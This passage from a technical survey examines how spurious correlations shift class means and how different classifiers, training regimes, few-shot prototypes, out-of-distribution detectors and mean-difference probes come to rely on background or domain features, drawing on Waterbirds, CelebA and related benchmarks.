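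A small first gradient step changes the average margin of the minority samples in proportion to $C-\rho S$, where $C$ and $S$ are the squared lengths of $m_c$ and $m_s$. If $\rho S > C$, the minority loss rises at first while the majority loss falls. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) derives the same threshold for a network modelled as two subnetworks, one for core and one for spurious features. In that model, the spurious subnetwork initially learns faster if and only if $\rho$ times the spurious feature strength exceeds the core feature strength.

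### What later steps change

Once the weights are nonzero, confidently correct samples lose influence and misclassified ones gain it. In the worked example, a first step with learning rate 1 gives $w = (0.5, 0.9)$. Averaged over the noise, $r_i$ is then 0.13 for a majority sample and 0.75 for a minority sample. The minority samples are 5% of the data but have 24% of the total weight in the second step.

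Training stops when the weighted sum of $y_i x_i$ is zero. For Gaussian noise and a large sample, this happens in the direction $m_c + k\,m_s$ with

$$k = \frac{R_{\text{maj}} - R_{\text{min}}}{R_{\text{maj}} + R_{\text{min}}},$$

where $R_{\text{maj}}$ and $R_{\text{min}}$ are the total weights $r_i$ of the majority and minority samples at the end. The trained classifier thus has the direction of a difference between class means, but for a dataset with a larger minority share. Solving the equation numerically for the worked example gives $k = 0.33$, the value for a dataset with one third minority samples:

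| Classifier | $k$ | Minority share with the same class-mean direction | Majority accuracy | Minority accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After one step (nearest class mean) | 0.90 | 5% | 98.7% | 10.3% |
| LDA | 0.51 | 24% | 98.3% | 23.2% |
| Logistic regression, fully trained | 0.33 | 33% | 97.4% | 39% |
| Balanced class means | 0 | 50% | 84.1% | 84.1% |

So longer training undoes part of the shift, and logistic regression ends up relying on the background less than LDA does. But this calculation has only two informative features and unlimited data. Under those conditions, the model can reduce the loss on waterbirds over land only by putting relatively less weight on the background, while a network with millions of weights can also reduce it in other ways.

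### The early phase of a two-layer network

*Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias* (Yang, Dziugaite and colleagues, 2024) analyzes a fully connected network with one hidden layer. The analysis builds on an earlier proof that such a network behaves almost like a linear model at the start of training. It is the basis of SPARE, a method for finding groups without domain labels.

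In their data model, each sample is the sum of a core vector $v_c$ for its class, a spurious vector $v_s$ and noise. After $t$ steps, the contributions of the two vectors to the network's output have approximately these sizes:

$$\text{core: } \kappa\, t\,\lVert v_c\rVert^2\,\frac{n_c}{n},\qquad \text{spurious: } \kappa\, t\,\lVert v_s\rVert^2\,\frac{n_{c,s}-n_{c',s}}{n}.$$

The constant $\kappa$ is the same in both expressions, $n_c$ is the size of class $c$, and $n_{c,s}$ and $n_{c',s}$ count the samples with the spurious feature in that class and in the other class. Both contributions grow linearly with the number of steps, and the spurious one also grows linearly with the difference $n_{c,s} - n_{c',s}$. With two equally common classes and domains, $n_c$ is $\tfrac12$ of the dataset and the difference is $\tfrac12\rho$ of it, so the ratio of spurious to core contribution is $\rho\lVert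 v_s\rVert^2/\lVert v_c\rVert^2$. The nearest-class-mean classifier has the same ratio, $\rho S/C$, so in this phase the hidden layer does not change the relative influence of bird and background.

The theorem assumes squared error, random initial weights, and core and spurious vectors at right angles to one another. The number of samples and the number of hidden units must both exceed the input dimension $d$, by a factor that grows with $d$. Training on raw Waterbirds images would violate this condition, since a 224 × 224 colour image has 150,528 input values and the training set has only 4,795 images. The result still seems to describe some practical cases. When Yang and colleagues trained a small convolutional network on coloured digits, the output depended almost entirely on colour up to the second epoch, or pass through the training set.

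They also describe a later phase, in which the near-linear model has converged. If the minority groups make up a vanishing share of the class, the core feature contributes at most about $\sqrt2\,R_s/R_c$ to the output for a majority sample, where $R_s$ and $R_c$ are the noise along the spurious and core features, each divided by that feature's length. If the spurious feature is much less noisy, the network therefore ignores the core feature almost completely. The bound is loose when the difference in noise is moderate. In the worked example, $R_s/R_c$ is one half, so the bound is 0.71, compared with a target output of 1.

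A linear approximation can also miss the core feature. In an exclusive-or (XOR) task, the class is $+1$ if two binary features agree and $-1$ if they differ. If all four combinations are equally common, each feature has the same mean in both classes, so $\Delta_{\text{core}}=0$ and the class means differ only by $\rho\,\Delta_{\text{spur}}$. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) analyses a two-layer network on such data with an added linear spurious feature. Unlike a linear model, this network can learn the XOR rule, but the spurious feature eventually suppresses it. The paper proves that the spurious feature always dominates at the maximal correlation.

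### Models that can memorise the minority

An overparameterised model can fit every training sample, and it can fit waterbirds over land without using the core feature. In 2020, Sagawa and colleagues found that this ability could greatly reduce worst-group accuracy, even when the training loss gave all groups equal total weight.

Their synthetic experiment used 3,000 training samples, 90% of them in the majority groups, with the 100 noisy core features and 100 cleaner spurious features already described. They passed the 200 features through a layer of fixed random weights and trained logistic regression on its outputs. Adding outputs made the model larger without changing the data. The lowest worst-group error, 28.5%, came from an underparameterised model. Worst-group error levelled off at about 55% for very large models, although their average error was lower.

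A classifier that used only the core features, with ideal weights, would have an error of 15.9% in every group. Classifying by the raw class means would give a minority error of about 42%, and the largest models did worse than that.

To check that the spurious features were responsible, Sagawa and colleagues set their mean to zero, which turned them into pure noise. An overparameterised model then had the lowest worst-group error, reversing the earlier order. Increasing model size also stopped being harmful when the groups were balanced or when the spurious features were noisier than the core ones.

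The same pattern appeared on real images. On CelebA, the smallest network had a worst-group error of 25.6%, while networks wide enough to fit all the training data had errors above 60%. On Waterbirds, the lowest worst-group error was 26.6%, reached with 90 random features, compared with 42.4% for the best model that fitted the training set perfectly.

Their explanation is based on how many samples each strategy has to memorise. In the synthetic data, a model that relies on the spurious features gets nearly all 2,700 majority samples right and has to memorise the 300 minority samples. A model that relies on the core features gets about 16% of all samples wrong, so it has to memorise around 480. With balanced groups, the spurious strategy would require memorising 1,500 samples, while the core strategy would still require only about 480.

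To turn this count into a proof, they simplified the model to one core feature, one spurious feature and a very large number of noise features. In so many dimensions the samples' noise vectors are almost at right angles, so the model can correct one sample's score through its noise vector without affecting the others. If gradient descent on the logistic loss can fit all the samples, it converges to the *max-margin* direction, the direction of the shortest weight vector that gives every sample a margin of at least 1. Let $\sigma_{\text{noise}}^2$ be the squared length of a noise vector. If the two informative features leave a sample short of this margin by $s$, making up the difference through its noise vector adds

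$$\frac{s^2}{\sigma_{\text{noise}}^2}$$

to the squared length of the weights. The weights on the core and spurious features therefore minimise their own squared length plus the sum of these costs. This is ordinary training with a squared loss on the shortfall, and the group weights in the original loss no longer appear in it. Multiplying a sample's loss by 19 changes how quickly the model fits that sample, but not the direction to which it finally converges.

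Sagawa and colleagues proved a worst-group error of at least two thirds in this setting, compared with less than one quarter for reweighted training without the noise features. The theorem applies only if at most 1 in 2,001 samples is in a minority group and there are at least 100 such samples, which requires a training set of over 200,000. It therefore doesn't cover Waterbirds, for which the evidence is experimental. Removing majority samples works better than reweighting them because it changes the number of samples each strategy has to memorise.

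### Very high dimensions bring the class means back

If the dimension is even larger relative to the signal, the fully trained classifier returns to the class-mean direction. Behnia and colleagues proved the main steps for the running model with noise variance 1, $C \ge S$ and a dimension $d$ well above $n^2$. A sample's squared length is then about $d$, and its inner products with other samples are far smaller. A step along $y_i x_i$ therefore raises the margin of sample $i$ far more than the margin of any other sample.

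As a result, easy samples don't lose their influence. Behnia and colleagues showed that the ratio between the influences of any two samples stays bounded throughout training, and that all samples end with the same margin. The weight vector is approximately proportional to $\sum_i y_i x_i$, the direction of the first step. This regime is far from ordinary practice, because $n^2$ is about 23 million for the 4,795 Waterbirds images, while many embeddings have only about 2,000 dimensions.

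The same analysis shows which changes to the loss survive long training. Behnia and colleagues studied the *vector-scaling* (VS) loss,

$$\omega_g \log\!\big(1+e^{-\Delta_g\,y\,w\cdot x+\iota_g}\big),$$

which has three settings for each group $g$. The weight $\omega_g$ and the offset $\iota_g$ affect how quickly the model fits a group, but not the final direction. The multiplier $\Delta_g$ changes that direction, because the model has to give group $g$ a margin proportional to $1/\Delta_g$. If $\Delta_g$ is proportional to group size, a minority sample in Waterbirds proportions needs a margin 19 times as large as a majority sample's.

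In very high dimensions, the trained weights are then approximately proportional to $\sum_i y_i x_i/\Delta_{g_i}$. The minority and majority samples have equal total weight in this sum, so it points along the difference between the balanced class means. Behnia and colleagues proved that worst-group error can approach zero with these multipliers. With offsets and weights alone, the error can stay above a fixed level if the imbalance is large and the spurious feature is about as strong as the core feature.

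Their upper bound doesn't depend on the number of minority samples, $n_-$, although that number should matter. Lai and Muthukumar (2024), in *Sharp analysis of out-of-distribution error for "importance-weighted" estimators in the overparameterized regime*, gave upper and lower bounds that do depend on $n_-$ and match up to constants. The table below shows how large $(C+S)^2$ must be for a group's error to approach zero when $C=S$. The numbers in brackets leave out constant factors and use the values from their simulation, $d=100{,}000$, $n=200$ and $n_-=10$.

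| Group | No adjustment | Margins adjusted for group size |
|---|---|---|
| Majority | $d/n$ (500) | $d/n_-$ (10,000) |
| Minority | $dn/n_-^2$ (200,000) | $d/n_-$ (10,000) |

The adjustment makes the minority groups 20 times easier in this sense and the majority groups 20 times harder. The spurious feature no longer helps classify majority samples, and the classifier depends heavily on ten noisy minority samples. Balanced class means have the same drawback. In the simulation, worst-group error fell as the required minority margin rose, until the multipliers matched the group sizes. Beyond that point, the majority groups had the higher error. Ridge regularisation, which penalises large weights, changed only the constants in the bounds.

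### Generative and discriminative classifiers

Logistic regression is *discriminative*, meaning that it models only the probability of the class given the features. LDA is *generative*, since it models the distribution of the features within each class and derives the class probabilities from it. A discriminative model learns little more from a majority sample once the background has made its prediction for that sample confidently correct. This does not happen in LDA, because every sample counts equally in the means and covariance, even if the model already fits it well.

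Li and colleagues compared LDA and logistic regression on a Gaussian dataset with a majority share of 0.9. The dataset has one core feature centred on $y$ with standard deviation 0.15, one spurious feature equal to $\pm B$, and 1,024 noise features. The core feature is precise enough to classify practically every sample. LDA gave the spurious feature almost no weight with as few as 16 training samples, and its majority and minority accuracies were nearly equal. Logistic regression gave the spurious feature substantial weight until it had thousands of samples, even though its average accuracy was similar to LDA's.

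When they raised the core feature's standard deviation to 0.6, the order reversed, and LDA did worse both on average and on the minority groups. Since LDA gives less weight to features that vary widely within a class, the noisier core feature lost most of its weight. With unlimited data, the contribution of the spurious feature to a typical score, relative to the core feature's, would be as follows:

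| Standard deviation of core feature | LDA | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.025 |
| 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.40 |

Logistic regression depends less than LDA on the spurious feature in both rows, as it does in the running model. With a core standard deviation of 0.6, its minority accuracy would be 84%, compared with 63% for LDA. LDA's advantage at 0.15 must therefore come from limited data. In that setting, logistic regression can fit the training set in many ways, and the noise features help it memorise samples.

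Other experiments by Li and colleagues fit this explanation. With 32 training samples, LDA did better both in average accuracy and under the changed distribution when the noise features had high variance, and logistic regression did better on both measures when their variance was low. In a region between, logistic regression had higher average accuracy, but LDA did better under the changed distribution.

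They also tested modern generative classifiers on real data. For images, they trained diffusion models, which learn to remove noise, and predicted the class for which the model removed the noise best. For text, they trained a language model that starts from the class label, and predicted the label that made the text most probable. No method used domain labels, and they selected the models by accuracy on the training distribution. The table shows worst-group accuracy, except for Camelyon17, where it shows accuracy on the unseen hospital. Its third column shows the best of four discriminative methods: ordinary training and three that try to reduce spurious correlations.

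| Dataset | Ordinary training | Best discriminative method | Generative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 32.2% | 32.9% | 79.4% |
| CelebA | 50.5% | 68.9% | 69.4% |
| Camelyon17 | 78.3% | 78.3% | 90.8% |
| FMoW | 27.5% | 31.8% | 35.8% |
| CivilComments | 53.3% | 58.1% | 61.4% |

The generative classifiers did best on all five, but on CelebA the lead was only half a point. On CivilComments, average accuracy on the training distribution fell from 90.6% to 79.8%. The large lead on Waterbirds also depends on a weak baseline. Ordinary training reached only 32.2%, about half of what Yao and colleagues reported for it, probably because Li and colleagues trained every model from scratch. Classification with diffusion models is also very slow, because the model must process each image many times for every class.

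These models are far more complex than LDA, so the Gaussian example can't fully explain their results. The gradients on CivilComments are more direct evidence. In the discriminative model, the gradients of majority samples quickly shrank toward zero, whereas in the generative model, majority and minority samples had gradients of similar size throughout training. When Li and colleagues also trained the discriminative model to model the text, with the label placed after it, worst-group accuracy stayed at about 35%, compared with 61.4% for the generative model with the same architecture.

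### Large learning rates

The same loss of influence by majority samples can also help. Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, trained networks at a range of learning rates, most of them with a constant rate until they fitted all the training samples. Accuracy on test sets without the spurious correlation generally rose with the learning rate. The table gives the lowest and highest accuracies in each range, averaged over several runs:

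| Dataset | Network | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits | Fully connected | 72.7% | 76.1% |
| Coloured digits | ResNet18 | 68.3% | 91.5% |
| Coloured digits | ResNet50 | 55.7% | 86.4% |
| Double MNIST | Fully connected | 69.3% | 72.5% |
| Double MNIST | ResNet50 | 42.0% | 95.7% |
| CelebA (worst group) | Swin Transformer | 40.9% | 48.2% |

Each Double MNIST image contains two digits. The task is to recognise the left one, but a brighter digit on the right usually indicates the class. In both digit datasets, 2.5% of the training samples go against the correlation. ResNets are deep convolutional networks. The Swin Transformer is a newer kind of image network, and in this experiment it started from pretrained weights.

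The effect is very large for deep networks on digits and much smaller for fully connected networks and on CelebA. The ranges for the ResNets start at a learning rate of 0.001, so they partly reflect how badly a poorly chosen learning rate performs. Someone who already tunes the learning rate would gain less.

Barsbey and colleagues propose that the network first learns the spurious feature, and that a large learning rate then makes the network's weights and scores grow quickly. If all scores grow by a factor $k$, the loss on a misclassified sample grows roughly in proportion to $k$, while the loss on a correctly classified sample shrinks exponentially. They argue that the confidently misclassified minority samples therefore soon dominate the gradient and push the network away from the spurious feature.

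The worked example behaves similarly. After a very large first step along the class-mean direction, only misclassified samples would still have much influence, and 79% of them are minority samples. With a learning rate of 1, minority samples have 24% of the weight in the second step. In logistic regression with few features, however, the learning rate affects only the path to the solution, because the loss has a single minimum. For the effect to last, the model must have many solutions that fit the training data, as a deep network does, so that early steps can determine which features it learns.

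An experiment on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, suggests that the early steps matter most. Keeping the learning rate at 0.1 for the first 1,000 steps and then reducing it to 0.001 gave almost the full benefit of the higher rate. The evidence for the mechanism is mainly that, across runs, test accuracy correlated strongly with the peak share of the loss that came from minority samples. That correlation could have other causes, and Barsbey and colleagues acknowledge that they don't have a complete explanation.

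### Where the class-mean prediction holds

The class means predict the model's behaviour best early in training. They give the exact direction of the first step for a linear model that starts from zero, and a good approximation for wide two-layer networks with enough data. They also describe fully trained linear models in extremely high dimensions, though few real datasets are close to that regime. In most practical cases, the final reliance on the background depends on how the model fits its minority samples. If it has to change its weights on the shared features to fit them, it ends up relying on the background less than the class means suggest. If it can memorise them instead, it can keep the early shift or even do worse than the class means, as the largest models of Sagawa and colleagues did. Group counts and group means therefore predict the initial direction of the error, but not how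 much of it remains after training.

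## What has been measured in trained networks and stored class means?

In the running model, the four group centres stay fixed while the correlation changes. A trained network computes its own features, so a stronger correlation could also move the centres. Zhang, Sohoni and colleagues (2022), in *Correct-N-Contrast*, tested this with coloured digits in five classes and five colours. They trained a small convolutional network at increasing majority shares, then measured how far apart it placed images of the same digit in different colours. Their *alignment loss* for two groups $g$ and $g'$ of one class is the average distance between their embeddings,

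$$L_{\text{align}}(g,g') = \frac{1}{n_g\,n_{g'}}\sum_{i\in g}\sum_{j\in g'}\lVert x_i - x_j\rVert .$$

As the majority share rose, this distance grew and worst-group accuracy fell. In the running model, the expected squared distance between two such samples is $\lVert\Delta_{\text{spur}}\rVert^2 + 2\sigma^2 d$, which doesn't depend on $p$, so the network must have learned a different embedding. If the distance grew because $\Delta_{\text{spur}}$ got longer, the correlation affects the class means both through the factor $\rho$ and by lengthening $\Delta_{\text{spur}}$.

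The distance could also have grown because the whole embedding became larger or noisier. Zhang and colleagues therefore estimated mutual information, which measures how much information the embedding contains about another variable and doesn't depend on scale. When the correlation was stronger, the embedding contained more information about the colour and less about the digit. Worst-group accuracy was especially low when the embedding contained more information about the colour than about the digit.

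They also proved a link between distance and loss. For each class, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\text{worst-group loss} - \text{average loss} \;\le\; B\,C_1 L_{\text{align}} + C_2\sqrt{\frac{8\log(m/\delta)}{n_{\min}}} .$$

Here $L_{\text{align}}$ is the largest alignment loss between any two groups of the class, $m$ is the number of groups, and $n_{\min}$ is the size of the smallest group. The constant $B$ limits the final layer's weights, $C_1$ limits how fast the loss changes with the scores, and $C_2$ is the largest possible loss. The first term arises because the final layer is linear, so it can't give very different scores to samples that lie close together.

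For the 56 waterbirds on land and $\delta = 0.05$, the second term alone is $0.73\,C_2$, and no gap can exceed $C_2$, so the bound is almost uninformative for Waterbirds. A large distance between groups also doesn't imply a large gap in loss, because the final layer can give no weight to the direction that separates them.

### Clusters in a hair-colour network

In *Out of Spuriousity*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2024) looked for domains in the embedding without using domain labels. They trained a network to recognise blond hair in CelebA, to a training accuracy of 95%, then used k-means to divide its embeddings of the training images into $k$ clusters, each around its own mean. For every cluster, they found the most common hair label and the most common gender, then calculated the share of images that matched.

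| Number of clusters | Match with hair colour | Match with gender |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 95.55% | 96.48% |
| 8 | 97.01% | 97.32% |
| 16 | 97.00% | 97.80% |

The clusters matched gender better than hair colour each time, but by less than one percentage point. The comparison with chance is more informative, because a single cluster of all the training images would score about 85% for hair colour, the share of non-blond people, and 58% for gender, the share of women. If the network encoded only hair colour, its non-blond clusters would mix men and women almost evenly, because 52% of non-blond people are women. A gender match of over 96% therefore means that the network separates men from women within the same class, although it was trained without gender labels.

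This supports the picture of four separate groups with a long spurious difference. It doesn't show that the correlation made the difference longer, because Le and colleagues did not compare their networks with ones trained on balanced data. Their networks started from weights pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and may have separated men from women before training on CelebA. The clusters don't show how far the class means moved either, since that also depends on the difference in shares.

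### What last-layer retraining recovers

A spurious difference can be long without shortening the core difference. Kirichenko and colleagues trained the same kind of pretrained network on several versions of Waterbirds and tested each network on birds with natural backgrounds and on birds with a uniform grey background. The table shows worst-group accuracy.

| Training images | Tested on land and water | Tested on grey |
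|---|---|---|
| Majority share 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| Majority share 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| Majority share 100% | 38.4% | 94% |
| Birds on grey only | 75.2% | 95.5% |

The correlation hardly mattered when the birds were shown on a grey background. Even the network trained without any minority images recognised them about as well as the one trained on balanced data. But this is a mild test, because a grey background removes the variation between backgrounds as well as the misleading signal, so a classifier can put a lot of weight on the background and still do well.

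The network in the last row was trained only on grey backgrounds, so it had no correlation to learn, but it reached only 75.2% on natural backgrounds. Unfamiliar or cluttered backgrounds can therefore lower worst-group accuracy without any spurious correlation, which may not fully explain the 73.8% either.

Kirichenko and colleagues tested what the embedding contains by keeping it fixed and training a new final layer on a small set with groups of equal size, a method they call deep feature reweighting. In one experiment, each image had a digit, 0 or 1, in the top half and an object that was harder to recognize in the bottom half. The object determined the class, and the digit matched the class in 95%, 99% or 100% of the training images. At 100%, ordinary training gave a worst-group accuracy of 0%.

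At 95% and 99% correlation, the new final layer did almost as well as a network trained and tested on the bottom halves alone. At 100%, the layer still did well when the bottom half showed another digit or a piece of clothing, but not when the bottom half showed a car or a truck. The core information can therefore be lost if the correlation is perfect and the core feature is much harder to learn than the spurious one.

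Le and colleagues later used this method as a baseline on three datasets. One was ISIC, a set of skin photographs in which 47% of the benign cases and none of the malignant ones have a coloured patch on the skin. To balance the groups, they added artificial patches to some malignant images.

| Worst-group accuracy | Waterbirds | CelebA | ISIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 74.9% | 49.7% | 34.4% |
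| New final layer, balanced groups | 91.5% | 88.3% | 77.7% |
| New final layer, balanced classes, groups guessed by clustering | 75.5% | 67.7% | 48.8% |

The embedding is the same in all three rows, so the large gains in the second row come from the final weights. Most of the error on these datasets therefore comes from how the network weights its features. The third row shows that retraining helps much less without true group labels.

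These results are compatible with those of Zhang and colleagues, because an embedding can become more sensitive to the domain and still keep enough core information for a linear classifier. But a better final layer doesn't improve a stored class mean. If we average the same embeddings over the original training set, the mean still contains the domain part.

### Does the network memorise its minority images?

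You, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, examined how a ResNet-50 fits the minority images of Waterbirds. Its accuracies were:

| Group | Training | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 97.3% | 97.0% |
| Landbirds on water | 47.8% | 35.7% |
| Waterbirds on land | 69.6% | 57.0% |
| Waterbirds on water | 97.6% | 96.3% |

The gap between training and test accuracy is about 12 points in both minority groups and at most 1.4 points in the majority groups, which suggests some memorisation. But the network misclassified more than half of the training images of landbirds on water, so it was far from memorising them all.

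You et al. then looked for the parts of the network responsible. For each group, they zeroed the one, two or three convolutional channels with the largest loss gradient. Training accuracy changed by up to 11.96 percentage points in the minority groups (22 of the 184 landbirds on water) and by at most 2.15 points in the majority groups. They conclude that a very small number of channels memorise the minority images.

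The difference in size may have a simpler explanation. A group with about 50% accuracy has many more samples near the boundary than a group with 97% accuracy. If the scores within each group are Gaussian, a small shift of all scores changes accuracy six to seven times as much in the first group as in the second. The observed ratio was 5.6, so even channels with no special role in memorisation could have produced it.

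Their comparison with test images is better evidence. When they altered the selected channels, minority training accuracy fell in nearly every setting, but minority test accuracy stayed relatively stable. A general disturbance should have affected both, since many minority test images must also lie near the boundary. However, the experiment measured accuracy, not the positions of the group means.

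### Neural collapse

When training continues after a network fits every training sample, the embeddings of each class often contract toward their class mean, the means spread out evenly, and the final layer's weights line up with them. Researchers call this *neural collapse*. In a fully collapsed network, training images of waterbirds over land and over water would have the same embedding, so the spurious difference would be zero on the training images and the class means would have no separate domain part.

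A network can place a memorised training photograph of a waterbird over land exactly on the waterbird mean, but place a similar new photograph among the landbirds. Training means could therefore look free of the domain even though the network relies on it, and only held-out images would reveal the problem. Kirichenko and colleagues found that retraining the final layer worked significantly better with held-out images than with the original training images. This result fits that explanation, but ordinary overfitting could also produce it.

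The networks described so far had not collapsed in this way. In the CelebA network, training images of the same class still formed separate clusters for men and women. The ResNet-50 of You and colleagues did not fit its minority images. So class means can still contain the domain part at the levels of training common in this research. These experiments don't show how much of the domain part would remain after much longer training.

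### Few-shot classifiers

Some systems still use class means after training, so the shift can affect them directly. A *few-shot classifier* learns new classes from a few labelled images. The prototypical network (ProtoNet), a well-known design, is a nearest-class-mean classifier built from the embeddings of these images.

Zheng, Ye and Zhang (2024), in *Benchmarking Spurious Bias in Few-Shot Image Classifiers*, tested ProtoNet and nine other methods on tasks with five classes. They used an image-captioning model to identify the attributes of each photograph. In the biased tasks, all labelled images of a class share an attribute, such as water in the pictures of lions. The test images of that class lack this attribute, and many have an attribute shared by another class's labelled images. Within a task, the correlation between class and attribute is thus perfect in the labelled images and often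 reversed in the test images.

For each task, Zheng and colleagues recorded the accuracy on the worst of the five classes, then averaged it over 3,000 tasks. ProtoNet had these results:

| Dataset | Labelled images per class | Random tasks | Biased tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| miniImageNet | 1 | 22.0% | 14.0% |
| miniImageNet | 5 | 52.0% | 32.1% |
| tieredImageNet | 1 | 27.1% | 14.5% |
| tieredImageNet | 5 | 62.5% | 31.0% |
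| CUB-200 (birds) | 1 | 46.6% | 34.6% |
| CUB-200 (birds) | 5 | 75.7% | 60.1% |

The loss is greater with five images than with one, as the running model predicts. A single image comes from a single domain, so a mean of one image contains the full $+m_s$ or $-m_s$ even in a random task. With $N$ random images from two equally common domains, the typical length of the domain part falls to $\lVert m_s\rVert/\sqrt N$, or 45% of its full length for $N=5$. In a biased task, all $N$ images come from the same domain, so the domain part keeps its full length and extra images help much less than in a random task.

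The drop in accuracy also depended on the kind of test image. With five labelled images on miniImageNet, accuracy across the ten methods fell by an average of 5.1 points when the test images only lacked their class's usual attribute, and by 13.3 points when they could also have another class's attribute. In the running model, a neutral background likewise does less harm than a misleading one.

These results don't show that averaging causes the loss in accuracy. Zheng and colleagues measured accuracy, not the positions of the prototypes, and methods that don't average also lost accuracy. On CUB-200 with five images, four methods lost more accuracy than ProtoNet, including two that fit a regression to the embeddings.

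### Probes that subtract means

Researchers use the same subtraction to look for concepts inside language models. They average a model's internal activations over true statements and over false ones, then treat the difference as a direction for truth. The shift formula applies unchanged. If 70% of the true statements and 30% of the false ones are about geography, and the effects of truth and topic are additive, the direction includes 0.4 times the difference in activations between geography and other topics.

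High accuracy on new statements with the same mix of topics can't rule this out, because topic also helps separate true from false statements there. A proper test would vary the share of geography among the true and false statements and check whether the direction changes.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

Class means can also help an out-of-distribution detector identify images that belong to none of the known classes. The detector can flag an image if it lies far from every mean. *Spurious-Aware Prototype Refinement for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Zohrabi, Hasani and colleagues, 2025) focuses on images outside the known classes that share a spurious feature with one of them. For Waterbirds, these are scenes of land or water without a bird.

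The worked example shows why these images are difficult. Place an empty lake at $(0,2)$, with the usual water signal and no bird signal. Leaving out noise, the distances to the nearest stored mean are:

| Image | Raw class means | Balanced class means | Four group means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird over water | 0.2 | 2.0 | 0 |
| Waterbird over land | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0 |
| Empty lake | 1.0 | 2.2 | 1.0 |

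With raw means, the empty lake scores as more familiar than a real waterbird over land. Balanced means reverse this order, but only by a small margin. Storing a separate mean for each group works best for this task, because a class with two distinct groups has few samples near its overall mean.

SPROD, the method of Zohrabi and colleagues, tries to find the group means without domain labels. It has three stages:

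1. Scale every embedding to length 1 and average the training embeddings of each class.
2. Classify the training images with these means. Within each class, average the correctly classified images separately from the misclassified ones, with one average for each wrong class.
3. Reassign every training image to the closest of its own class's averages, then compute the averages again.

The second stage assumes that images misclassified as class $m$ share spurious features with class $m$. The third stage accounts for minority images that were classified correctly and so ended up in the majority average. A new image's score is its distance to the closest final average.

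We can follow these steps in the worked example if we skip the scaling and assume unlimited data. The first stage gives a mean of $(1, 1.8)$ for waterbirds. The second splits this mean into $(1.02, 2.02)$ and $(0.66, -1.77)$, close to the true group means $(1,2)$ and $(1,-2)$. The minority average's first coordinate, $0.66$, is too low because misclassified birds tend to look less like waterbirds.

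The third stage moves the minority average to $(0.92, -1.39)$. This corrects most of the error in the bird coordinate but makes the background coordinate worse. Only 3% of the waterbirds over water are assigned to the wrong group, but waterbirds over water outnumber those over land 19 to 1, so the misassigned birds make up 37% of the supposed minority. If we halve the noise, both stages find the minority mean almost exactly. The third stage therefore needs well-separated groups, especially when the minority is very small.

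Zohrabi and colleagues compared SPROD with 11 other detectors on five datasets. The table shows AUC, which here is the probability that a detector scores a random image from a known class as more familiar than a random image from outside the known classes.

| Detector | Waterbirds | CelebA | UrbanCars | Animals MetaCoCo | Spurious ImageNet | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier's highest probability | 62.3% | 46.0% | 38.5% | 79.7% | 83.1% | 61.9% |
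| Gaussian around each class mean | 90.2% | 57.8% | 91.8% | 62.9% | 58.4% | 72.2% |
| Nearest training images | 98.6% | 54.5% | 91.1% | 79.7% | 77.4% | 80.3% |
| SPROD | 98.8% | 61.6% | 97.4% | 82.1% | 85.3% | 85.0% |

An AUC below 50% means the detector usually ranks the unfamiliar image as the more familiar one. The classifier's own probability had an AUC below 50% on CelebA, where the unfamiliar images show bald men, and on UrbanCars, where they show backgrounds and objects without cars. SPROD did best on all five datasets but was not much better than chance on CelebA.

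SPROD leads the nearest-image detector by only 0.2 points on Waterbirds. The nearest-image detector stores individual images and never averages over groups, so its good result fits the idea that averaging causes much of the problem. But the detectors differ in many ways, so the comparison doesn't show how much SPROD gains from refining the means.

In the main comparison, the embeddings came from a pretrained network with no further training on these datasets. Any domain part in the class means therefore comes from the unequal mix of images being averaged, not from biased training of the embedding. When Zohrabi and colleagues trained the network further on Waterbirds, detection generally got worse, particularly for detectors that use the embeddings. Raising the majority share from 50% to 90% also lowered performance for most detectors, though SPROD remained fairly stable.

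### Confidence scores on Waterbirds

CLIP needs only text descriptions to classify birds. In *To Trust Or Not To Trust Your Vision-Language Model's Prediction*, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2025) used class means to estimate whether CLIP's prediction is correct. They computed each mean by averaging a second vision network's embeddings of 16 labelled images from the class. Their confidence score is CLIP's probability for the predicted class plus the cosine similarity between the new image's embedding and that class's mean.

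When the 16 images came from the biased Waterbirds training set, the score still outperformed CLIP's probability alone, but by a smaller margin. When the images came from the test set, which lacks this bias, the score's AUC for telling correct predictions from wrong ones was 79.8% on the remaining test images, compared with 76.7% for CLIP's probability alone. At a threshold that accepts 95% of the correct predictions, the score reduced the share of wrong predictions accepted from 84.4% to 76.6%.

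This is closer to a test of the means than a simple drop in accuracy would be, because CLIP's predictions stay the same and only the images used to compute the means change. The means are rough estimates, though. With a majority share of 95%, a random sample of 16 images has a 44% chance of containing no minority images. In an evenly divided class, the share of water images in such a sample would typically differ from 50% by about 12 percentage points.

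### Synthetic old classes and real new ones

In class-incremental learning, a network learns classes in stages and must still recognise the old ones. If privacy rules or storage limits prevent old photographs from being kept, an image generator can supply synthetic replacements. All training images of old classes are then synthetic, while those of the newest classes can all be real, so class and domain can be perfectly correlated.

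*Breaking the Synthetic-Real Domain Shortcut for Training-Free Generative Replay-based Class Incremental Learning* (2026) measures the damage on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, which the network learned in ten stages. Accuracy averaged only 33.3% across the stages. The network could still distinguish classes within any one stage, but it assigned most real photographs of old classes to classes from the newest stage.

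The missing group here is real photographs of old classes. The paper's method, DREAM, also generates synthetic images of the newest classes, which adds a third group. It can then estimate the difference between real and synthetic images on the newest classes and apply it to the old ones. Estimating the missing group in Waterbirds when there are no images of waterbirds over land involves the same extrapolation from three groups to a fourth. Both cases assume that the difference is the same across classes.

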